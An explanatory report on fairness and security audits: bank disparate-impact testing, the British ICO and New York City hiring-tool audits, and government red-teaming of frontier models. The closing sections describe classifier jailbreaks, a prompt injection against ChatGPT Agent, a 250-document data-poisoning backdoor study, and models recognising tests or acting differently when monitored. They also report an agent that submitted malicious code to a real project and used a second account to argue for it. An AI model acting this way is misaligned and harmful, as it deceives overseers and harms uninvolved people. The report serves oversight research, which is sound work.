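When a bank wants to release a model despite a disparate impact, staff often write a business justification memo for the regulator. It lists the variables, the model's performance, the test results and any viable alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them. The memo would be very useful to an auditor if the bank had searched seriously for alternatives. One participant said that many institutions mostly wanted "a credible performance" of searching to satisfy the regulator. A bank can fill the memo with a drop-one analysis that found nothing, even though this doesn't show that no fairer model exists.

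### The wall between builders and testers

Many banks keep the people who build a credit model apart from those who test it for discrimination. Only the testers may see data on applicants' race or ethnicity. This separation makes the testers more independent and is also meant to avoid disparate treatment. Banks worry that if modellers had the data, race might influence the model's design, or a court might conclude that it had.

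The wall between testers and builders often keeps the test results from the builders too. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed, the builders "would just be told to change the model" without seeing the analysis. They had to guess at a fix, send the new version back and wait for another result. This might take a few rounds for a simple scorecard, but testers of a complex model first have to learn how it works, and a vendor said that the arrangement in effect required two complete modelling teams. Another engineer wanted to deal with fairness during development but found the testers reluctant even to talk, and later left the company partly for that reason.

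Some banks have begun to let the people who build lending models take part in testing them for discrimination. In one arrangement, the builders run the disparate-impact tests themselves, but only after they have finished their best model. Another bank gives its modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The bank limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out what the hidden data contained and tune the model to it.

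The same legal worry discourages banks from using many of the methods researchers have developed to reduce bias, since most of these need demographic data during training. Black and colleagues think that banks interpret the law too cautiously, though they leave the legal argument to other scholars. Whether or not the banks' caution is justified, it leads many of them to use methods that their own engineers consider inferior.

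### Examiners and lawsuits

Customers can sue a lender for discrimination, but participants said they worried more about examinations. Examiners from a financial regulator routinely visit lenders to look for evidence of discrimination, whether or not anyone has complained. They can tell a lender to correct a weakness and begin formal enforcement if it does not. A lawyer at one bank said the bank documented its searches for fairer models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of the risk of being sued.

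Bank examiners can ask for a lending model's results for every applicant. In employment, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law depends almost entirely on complaints from individuals. Few people are in a position to complain, because an applicant rejected by a model rarely knows how it treated anyone else. New York City does, however, require bias audits of some hiring software.

Comparisons with other industries give the finding some support. A participant who knew the insurance business saw no regular bias testing there and expected none unless the law required it. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners with experience across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They found that fairness work was inconsistent and that practitioners often put deadlines, model performance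 and missing features ahead of it. But these practitioners worked on many kinds of product, so they differ from bank staff in more than regulation.

The interviews are better evidence of what motivates fair-lending staff than of what examinations achieve. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and 35 took part. None came from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Participants may have described their employers' practices too favourably, or left out things that lawyers had told them not to discuss. The study also did not measure whether examined lenders had smaller gaps in approvals than other lenders. Examinations and legal penalties also overlap as motives, since an examination can lead to enforcement, and one lawyer's team used news of other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards at its own company.

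### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Work that depends on examiners can weaken when government priorities change. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. The CFPB had already said in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias based on statistical evidence alone, which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its review of disparate impact. The CFPB proposed changing Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments. It published the final rule, with no substantive changes from the proposal, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

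Regulation B now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act neither mentions such claims nor contains the language about effects that courts have relied on in other discrimination laws. The original regulation relied on congressional committee reports instead, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Court had already accepted disparate impact. It adds that Congress amended the Act repeatedly over fifty years without rejecting that interpretation.

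The rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral variable as a stand-in for race. Banks therefore have reason to keep reviewing their variables, but the regulation gives them much less reason to measure unintended disparities or search for a fairer model.

Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both cases appear to be pending. NCLC points out that even if the rule survives, borrowers could still bring disparate-impact claims under the Act, though they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of it.

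Other laws give lenders reasons to keep testing. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and several states have similar rules for other credit. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). They argue that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids, the same fear that led banks to keep race data away from their modellers.

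The rule's effect on federal enforcement is clearer than its effect on the tests that banks run. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule, so they can't show whether lenders have since cut back on testing. The CFPB's capacity to examine companies has also been in doubt. Berry (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* that an appeals court in June blocked an attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the agency's staff. If the interview participants were right about what motivates lenders, lenders are most likely to cut testing where no other law covers disparate impact. A mortgage lender still has to consider the Fair Housing Act, but a company that makes car loans in a state without its own disparate-impact law now has little outside pressure to look for a fairer model.

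## Audits of hiring software in Britain and New York City

Bank examiners inspect lending models, and Black and colleagues consider these inspections the main reason that lenders test them. No US agency routinely inspects hiring software in the same way. Britain and New York City have each tried another way of examining these tools. In Britain, the data protection regulator inspected companies that build or supply them and advised each one privately. New York City requires employers to have an outside auditor calculate a few bias figures every year and to publish the results.

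### The British inspections

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) carried out its audits between August 2023 and May 2024. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), does not name the companies, give their number or describe how the ICO chose them. All the companies agreed to take part, so they may have been more confident about their practices than the rest of the industry.

Some of the tools searched databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others scored applications, or assessed candidates through games, tests and interview transcripts. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that analyse biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews.

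The auditors examined the same ten areas at every firm, including data collection, bias, security and contracts. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO lists no tests of its own, such as tests for bias or for leaks of training data, so its findings on accuracy and bias depend on the firms' records and what their staff said.

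### What the inspectors found

Most firms had considered how little data they needed. The worst problems were in tools that search for candidates. Some suppliers had copied profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, or bought them from data vendors, and the people profiled rarely knew. One company publicly said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

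Several firms checked their tools for bias by guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO objected that such guesses are too inaccurate to monitor bias and that firms often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. It told the firms to ask candidates directly, for example through an optional survey after the recruitment process. American banks rely on similar estimates to test their lending models.

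One company let recruiters filter suggested candidates by inferred gender or ethnicity, which the ICO thought was unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis. The company had not tested its search tool for bias and relied instead on an outside organisation, which had tested the tool only on artificial data.

Most firms measured accuracy before release and at least periodically afterwards. Many also checked for bias with the American four-fifths rule, which does not appear in Britain's Equality Act. One supplier had not run a planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO accepted this only because the tool's grades were indicative and recruiters corrected them. It said this standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions by itself.

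Contracts often left it unclear who was responsible for candidates' data. UK law gives most duties to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. Several suppliers wrongly called themselves processors, although they were using candidates' data to develop their own products. In one case, the supplier's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the supplier's.

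The ICO also described good practice at one company that grades written applications. The company collected no more than ten years of job history. It trained a separate version of its tool for each employer, using only that employer's applicants, and invited applicants to give demographic details only so that it could check for bias. Training separate versions avoids using one employer's applicants to build a product for another, but a small employer may have too few applicants to train or check its own version well.

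The audits also found that some firms had written their data protection impact assessments after launch or just before the auditors arrived. The ICO wants these done early in development, before a firm processes anyone's data. Another firm had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

### How the firms responded

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The firms fully accepted 97% of the recommendations and partly accepted the rest. They gave the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of privacy risks in their own tools. This is a high score from companies that had just been inspected, and it suggests that they had not fully understood the risks before.

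It is less clear how much the firms fixed. ICO (2024) said in its press release that it had followed up and confirmed that the firms had implemented its recommended actions. The weaker claim in its full report is safer to rely on. There, ICO said it had followed up with certain firms that still had significant risks or areas of non-compliance, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. One firm quoted in the press release said it was still working on them.

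The ICO also published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool, scheduled a webinar for January 2025, and said it would next work with organisations that use the tools. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, called the results an "unprecedented insight" into information that companies usually guard closely.

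### What New York makes employers calculate

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to assess job applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

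The auditor has to make these calculations for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination, such as Hispanic women:

1. If the tool selects people, calculate the share of the group that it selects.
2. If the tool gives scores, calculate the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone.
3. Divide the result by that of the group with the highest rate.

The last figure, the impact ratio, is the adverse impact ratio that banks use. The published summary must include these figures, the source of the data and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

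The law sets no pass mark for audits. Employers do not have to take any specific action because of a bad result, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must still obey anti-discrimination laws, which other bodies enforce.

The calculation for scoring tools has a serious weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that comparing shares above the median cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits. The invented figures below show how much the median can hide when an employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers:

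| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Score above the median | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 100 | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer could publish a perfect ratio even though a man was more than twice as likely as a woman to get an interview.

### What the audit leaves out

An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 need not examine age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A Local Law 144 audit could have missed this, because a tool can treat men and women of every race alike and still reject older people.

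The law also does not require the auditor to check validity, meaning whether a score measures what the employer thinks it does. Consumer Reports gives the example of a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app made such mistakes equally often for every group, its impact ratios would still look good.

The calculation also leaves out privacy, so an auditor could approve a tool without asking where its data came from or how long the supplier keeps it. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

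Some auditors would prefer to do more than the calculation that New York City's law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, adds two questions: how the organisation controls the risk of disparate impact, and how it decides which harms to reduce first. The ICO's auditors asked similar questions. The required calculation is routine enough that the audit firm Eticas built software to automate it, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that they still had problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of measures.

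### Who decides whether the law applies

The employer decides, at least at first. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as explained in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer must do one of three things:

- rely only on the tool's output
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
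- use it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached

If recruiters give an applicant's software score the same weight as a quick look at the CV, the employer can argue that the law does not apply. The score might still determine most outcomes if recruiters rarely disagree with it, but an outsider could not tell whether it did.

The law also does not apply to tools that search for people who have not yet applied for a specific job. Some of the worst problems the ICO found were in these tools, including the hidden databases and the filters for gender and ethnicity.

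### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices about the use of a tool from 13. The low number of audits looks like widespread noncompliance.

An employer with no audit on its website may or may not be breaking the law. It might use no such tool, use one only to find candidates, or have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody can tell from the website which explanation is right.

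This discretion could also make hiring software look better in published audits than it generally is. An employer whose audit goes badly can stop using the tool or give it less weight, and may then no longer have to publish anything.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. New York City keeps no public register of audits, so they had to search company websites one by one. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

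In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller collection by Wright and colleagues, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because a report can easily contain one low ratio among many high ones. The 13 distinct reports in that collection contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, particularly for small groups.

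Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could change the results:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45% of Black applicants (90 of 200) and 50% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Suppose also that another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. If all 100 were Black and selected, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

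By this method, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even that is high enough that a ratio just above 0.8 should not reassure readers.

New York City forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex when that information is missing. This rule resembles the ICO's position and avoids the errors of guessing race from surnames, but it means that an audit can leave out most of the people the tool assessed. A better survey of applicants would help with both problems, though some people will always decline to answer.

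Employers can also publish an audit that includes little or no data on their own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data. This is hard to avoid if the audit must come before the tool is used. But one employer may interview the top half of its applicants and another only the top tenth, so their pooled result may not accurately describe either one.

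Auditors in New York City may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show anything about how the tool treats real people.

Auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors choose favourable figures. An auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's supplier, or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve or license auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor awarded passes even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit by that auditor marked as a failure.

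### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the city had not designed or implemented an effective enforcement system, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors called the city's 311 line to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias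 audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

Even a working telephone line would not have solved the problem, because applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that the employer used it. They are less likely to find out, and therefore to complain, if the employer ignored its duty to give notice.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation. The comparison does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit, because all 32 companies had published one.

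Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had held public hearings and met with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and it preferred to educate employers first. But the state found that the department had largely failed to use the city's technology office, which was available to help, when checking companies.

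Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Employers that publish nothing therefore have little reason to expect an investigation unless somebody complains.

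### Private advice or public figures

| | ICO's audits | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The regulator's own staff | An auditor hired by the employer or the tool's supplier |
| What they examine | How a company builds and runs its tools | How often one tool favours each group |
| What the public sees | General findings, with no company names | Figures for a named employer or supplier |
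| After a bad result | Recommendations, with legal powers in reserve | No action required by this law |
| How often | Once, with some follow-up | Every year |

ICO's approach is better at finding faults that do not appear in a tool's results. Selection rates would not have revealed the database that never expired or the privacy policies that referred to each other. ICO can also take civil enforcement action or prosecute, which gives firms a reason to take its findings seriously even when the audit is voluntary. However, an employer choosing between two tools cannot find out whether either supplier took part in the audits or how it did. Anonymity may have persuaded firms to take part, but it also protects them from pressure from customers.

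New York's law lets outsiders check companies' audits, which is a real achievement even if the audits are often poor. Gerchick and colleagues could identify random test scores and missing data only because the law had made companies publish their audits. But Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless". The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

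A regulator could combine the two approaches by inspecting suppliers and publishing named results. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish every audit on one public website. This would make audits much easier to find and compare. It would not cover employers that decide the law does not apply to them, unless they also had to register the tool and explain that decision.

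New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees. Other states have not copied the city's audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use it. By June, the state had postponed the detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut will require notices starting in October 2027, and its courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. Employers there will therefore have a reason to test their tools, but they will not have to show applicants the results.

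## Government security tests before a model's release

The American and British governments test some of the most capable general-purpose AI models for security weaknesses, often before the public can use them. The testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of Britain's technology ministry. Companies take part voluntarily, as with the ICO's inspections. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

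OpenAI and Anthropic both described the institutes' findings on 12 September 2025, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), respectively. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, and AISI referred readers to the two accounts. But the companies chose which findings to publish, and neither gave figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after a fix.

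The work was closer to red-teaming than to a full audit. The testers looked for ways to bypass the safeguards and did not publish a judgment on whether either company met a standard.

### What the testers could inspect

A modern chatbot has several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs, called classifiers or monitors, check what goes in and what comes out, and the company can ban accounts that keep setting them off. OpenAI and Anthropic let the testers take these layers apart:

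| Type of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished safeguards | Prototypes that the public had never used | Early versions of its classifiers |
| Weaker protection | Models with some safeguards removed; some protections and account bans switched off | Models ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
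| Signals during an attack | The written reasoning of its monitor models | The classifiers' scores |

A tester can start with an unprotected model to see whether it can produce anything dangerous, then add one safeguard at a time to see which one stops the attack. The scores show whether a failed attack came close. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have this access, so some of the same flaws would be much harder for them to find.

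Neither company lists the model's parameters or training data among the things it shared. The testers seem to have had far more than black-box access but less than full white-box access. They could not have found poisoned data by searching the training data.

### Flaws, repairs and retests

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI studied the system before release but attacked the released product. The testers found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a form of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it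 fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair was quick, but the flaws had already reached the public, and early access had not been enough to reveal them. Either flaw alone would probably have scored low in a failure modes and effects analysis.

AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules, or retraining its classifiers. Some flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out unchecked.

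According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. But this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban the account. That depends on OpenAI acting on the warnings, which an attacker might try to avoid by using many accounts.

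Both institutes also tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude models, including Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past early versions with hidden instructions, disguised text, and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. They also built software that improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it fixed the flaws involving hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised text. When it published its account, which doesn't include repair times, it was still using the automated attack to improve its safeguards.

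One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. A redesign can also stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet, but testers then have to repeat their earlier tests.

AISI's wider results suggest real but limited progress. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The need for that much expert work might deter a casual user but not a determined group.

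### What to check earlier in development

Testers who receive a finished model learn little about who handled it beforehand. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are now emerging earlier, during development itself. A security audit should therefore begin well before the release tests:

| What to examine | Evidence to ask for | What a release test could miss |
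|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | A dated list of sources, with a digital fingerprint of each file | A file that someone changed after the team approved it |
| Who can alter the data | Access lists and a log of every change, including those by contractors | Planted documents that affect the model only in rare situations |
| How the developer guards the parameters | A list of all copies, who can read them, and records of downloads | A stolen copy |
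| What tools an agent may use | Its accounts, permissions and network connections | A dangerous permission that the agent did not use during the test |

Stolen parameters are especially dangerous because classifiers and account bans are separate from the model, so a thief would not be restricted by them. Versions with the safeguards removed, like those OpenAI and Anthropic made for the testers, would be even more useful to a thief. An auditor should ask where those versions are and when the developer will delete them.

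An auditor testing an agent should try forbidden actions as well as read the list of permissions. For example, if the documents say the agent has no internet access, the auditor can try to open a web page from inside the agent's environment.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption from earlier research on data poisoning, that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model this would be an impractical amount of text, so a model's size seemed to offer some protection. Most of the researchers on the paper worked at AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI.

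Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger, but write normally otherwise.

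The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the 260 billion tokens in the largest models' training data:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An auditor is unlikely to find the 250 poisoned documents with spot checks. If the ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models' training data would contain roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably miss the backdoor too, because it has no effect without the trigger.

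This makes records of the data's origin more valuable, though they can't rule out tampering if anyone can edit the source. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They also warn that attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened that attack.

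These results do not show that 250 documents could compromise a leading commercial model, because the models in the study were much smaller. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and making an agent steal files in a particular situation might take many more examples. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

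### When a model recognises a test

Good test results can also mislead if the model has recognised the test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the research, adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

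A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic therefore looked in Mythos 5.2's internal calculations for signs that recognising a test had influenced a substantive choice. An automated judge found such signs in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

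The more a model's behaviour improves when it recognises a test, the more the results can understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it identifies as tests and 5% of those it treats as real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 1.4%, while the rate for customers may be closer to 5%.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspects a test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI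 Monitorability*, that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team expected.

Models can also respond to who the user seems to be. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude details that identified its user as one of 280 people: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude had to do tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, grading an answer or responding to a borderline request.

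The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Differences between individuals could be larger. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to respond with suspicion to borderline requests from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than to the same requests from ordinary users. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely. Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, although the researchers could see just a summary of that reasoning.

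Zhong and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from several companies. When the user appeared to be Askell, 22 of the models were less confident about their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned her identity in their reasoning, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 63% of the time.

The researchers found nothing obviously harmful, and the study did not compare tests with ordinary use. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. A well-known tester who works under their own name might also get different results than a customer would. Auditors could check for this by repeating some tests under several identities.

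### The July 2026 test that reached real people

Making a test more realistic can make it harder to recognise, but it can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well models could break into computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to measure their full capabilities.

One task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated company network. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, describes the most serious run:

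1. Anthropic's Mythos 5 at first kept to the rules that AISI had set, but failed to break in.
2. It worked out that a server in the simulated network sometimes used a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
3. It created a GitHub account and submitted malicious code to the project, so that the server would download it.
4. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model submitted a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it.
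5. It was still pressing for approval when it reached its limit on the amount of text it could process.

The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. But in 10 of AISI's 122 attempts with several models, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 separate instances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

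AISI identified five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the internet access, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

Clearer instructions might have helped, but a later experiment suggests they would not have been enough. AISI recreated the session, paused Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and warned it of the risks. The model went ahead anyway, after reasoning that its target was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often reached this conclusion for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

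Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned that a situation involving a real maintainer was a simulation.

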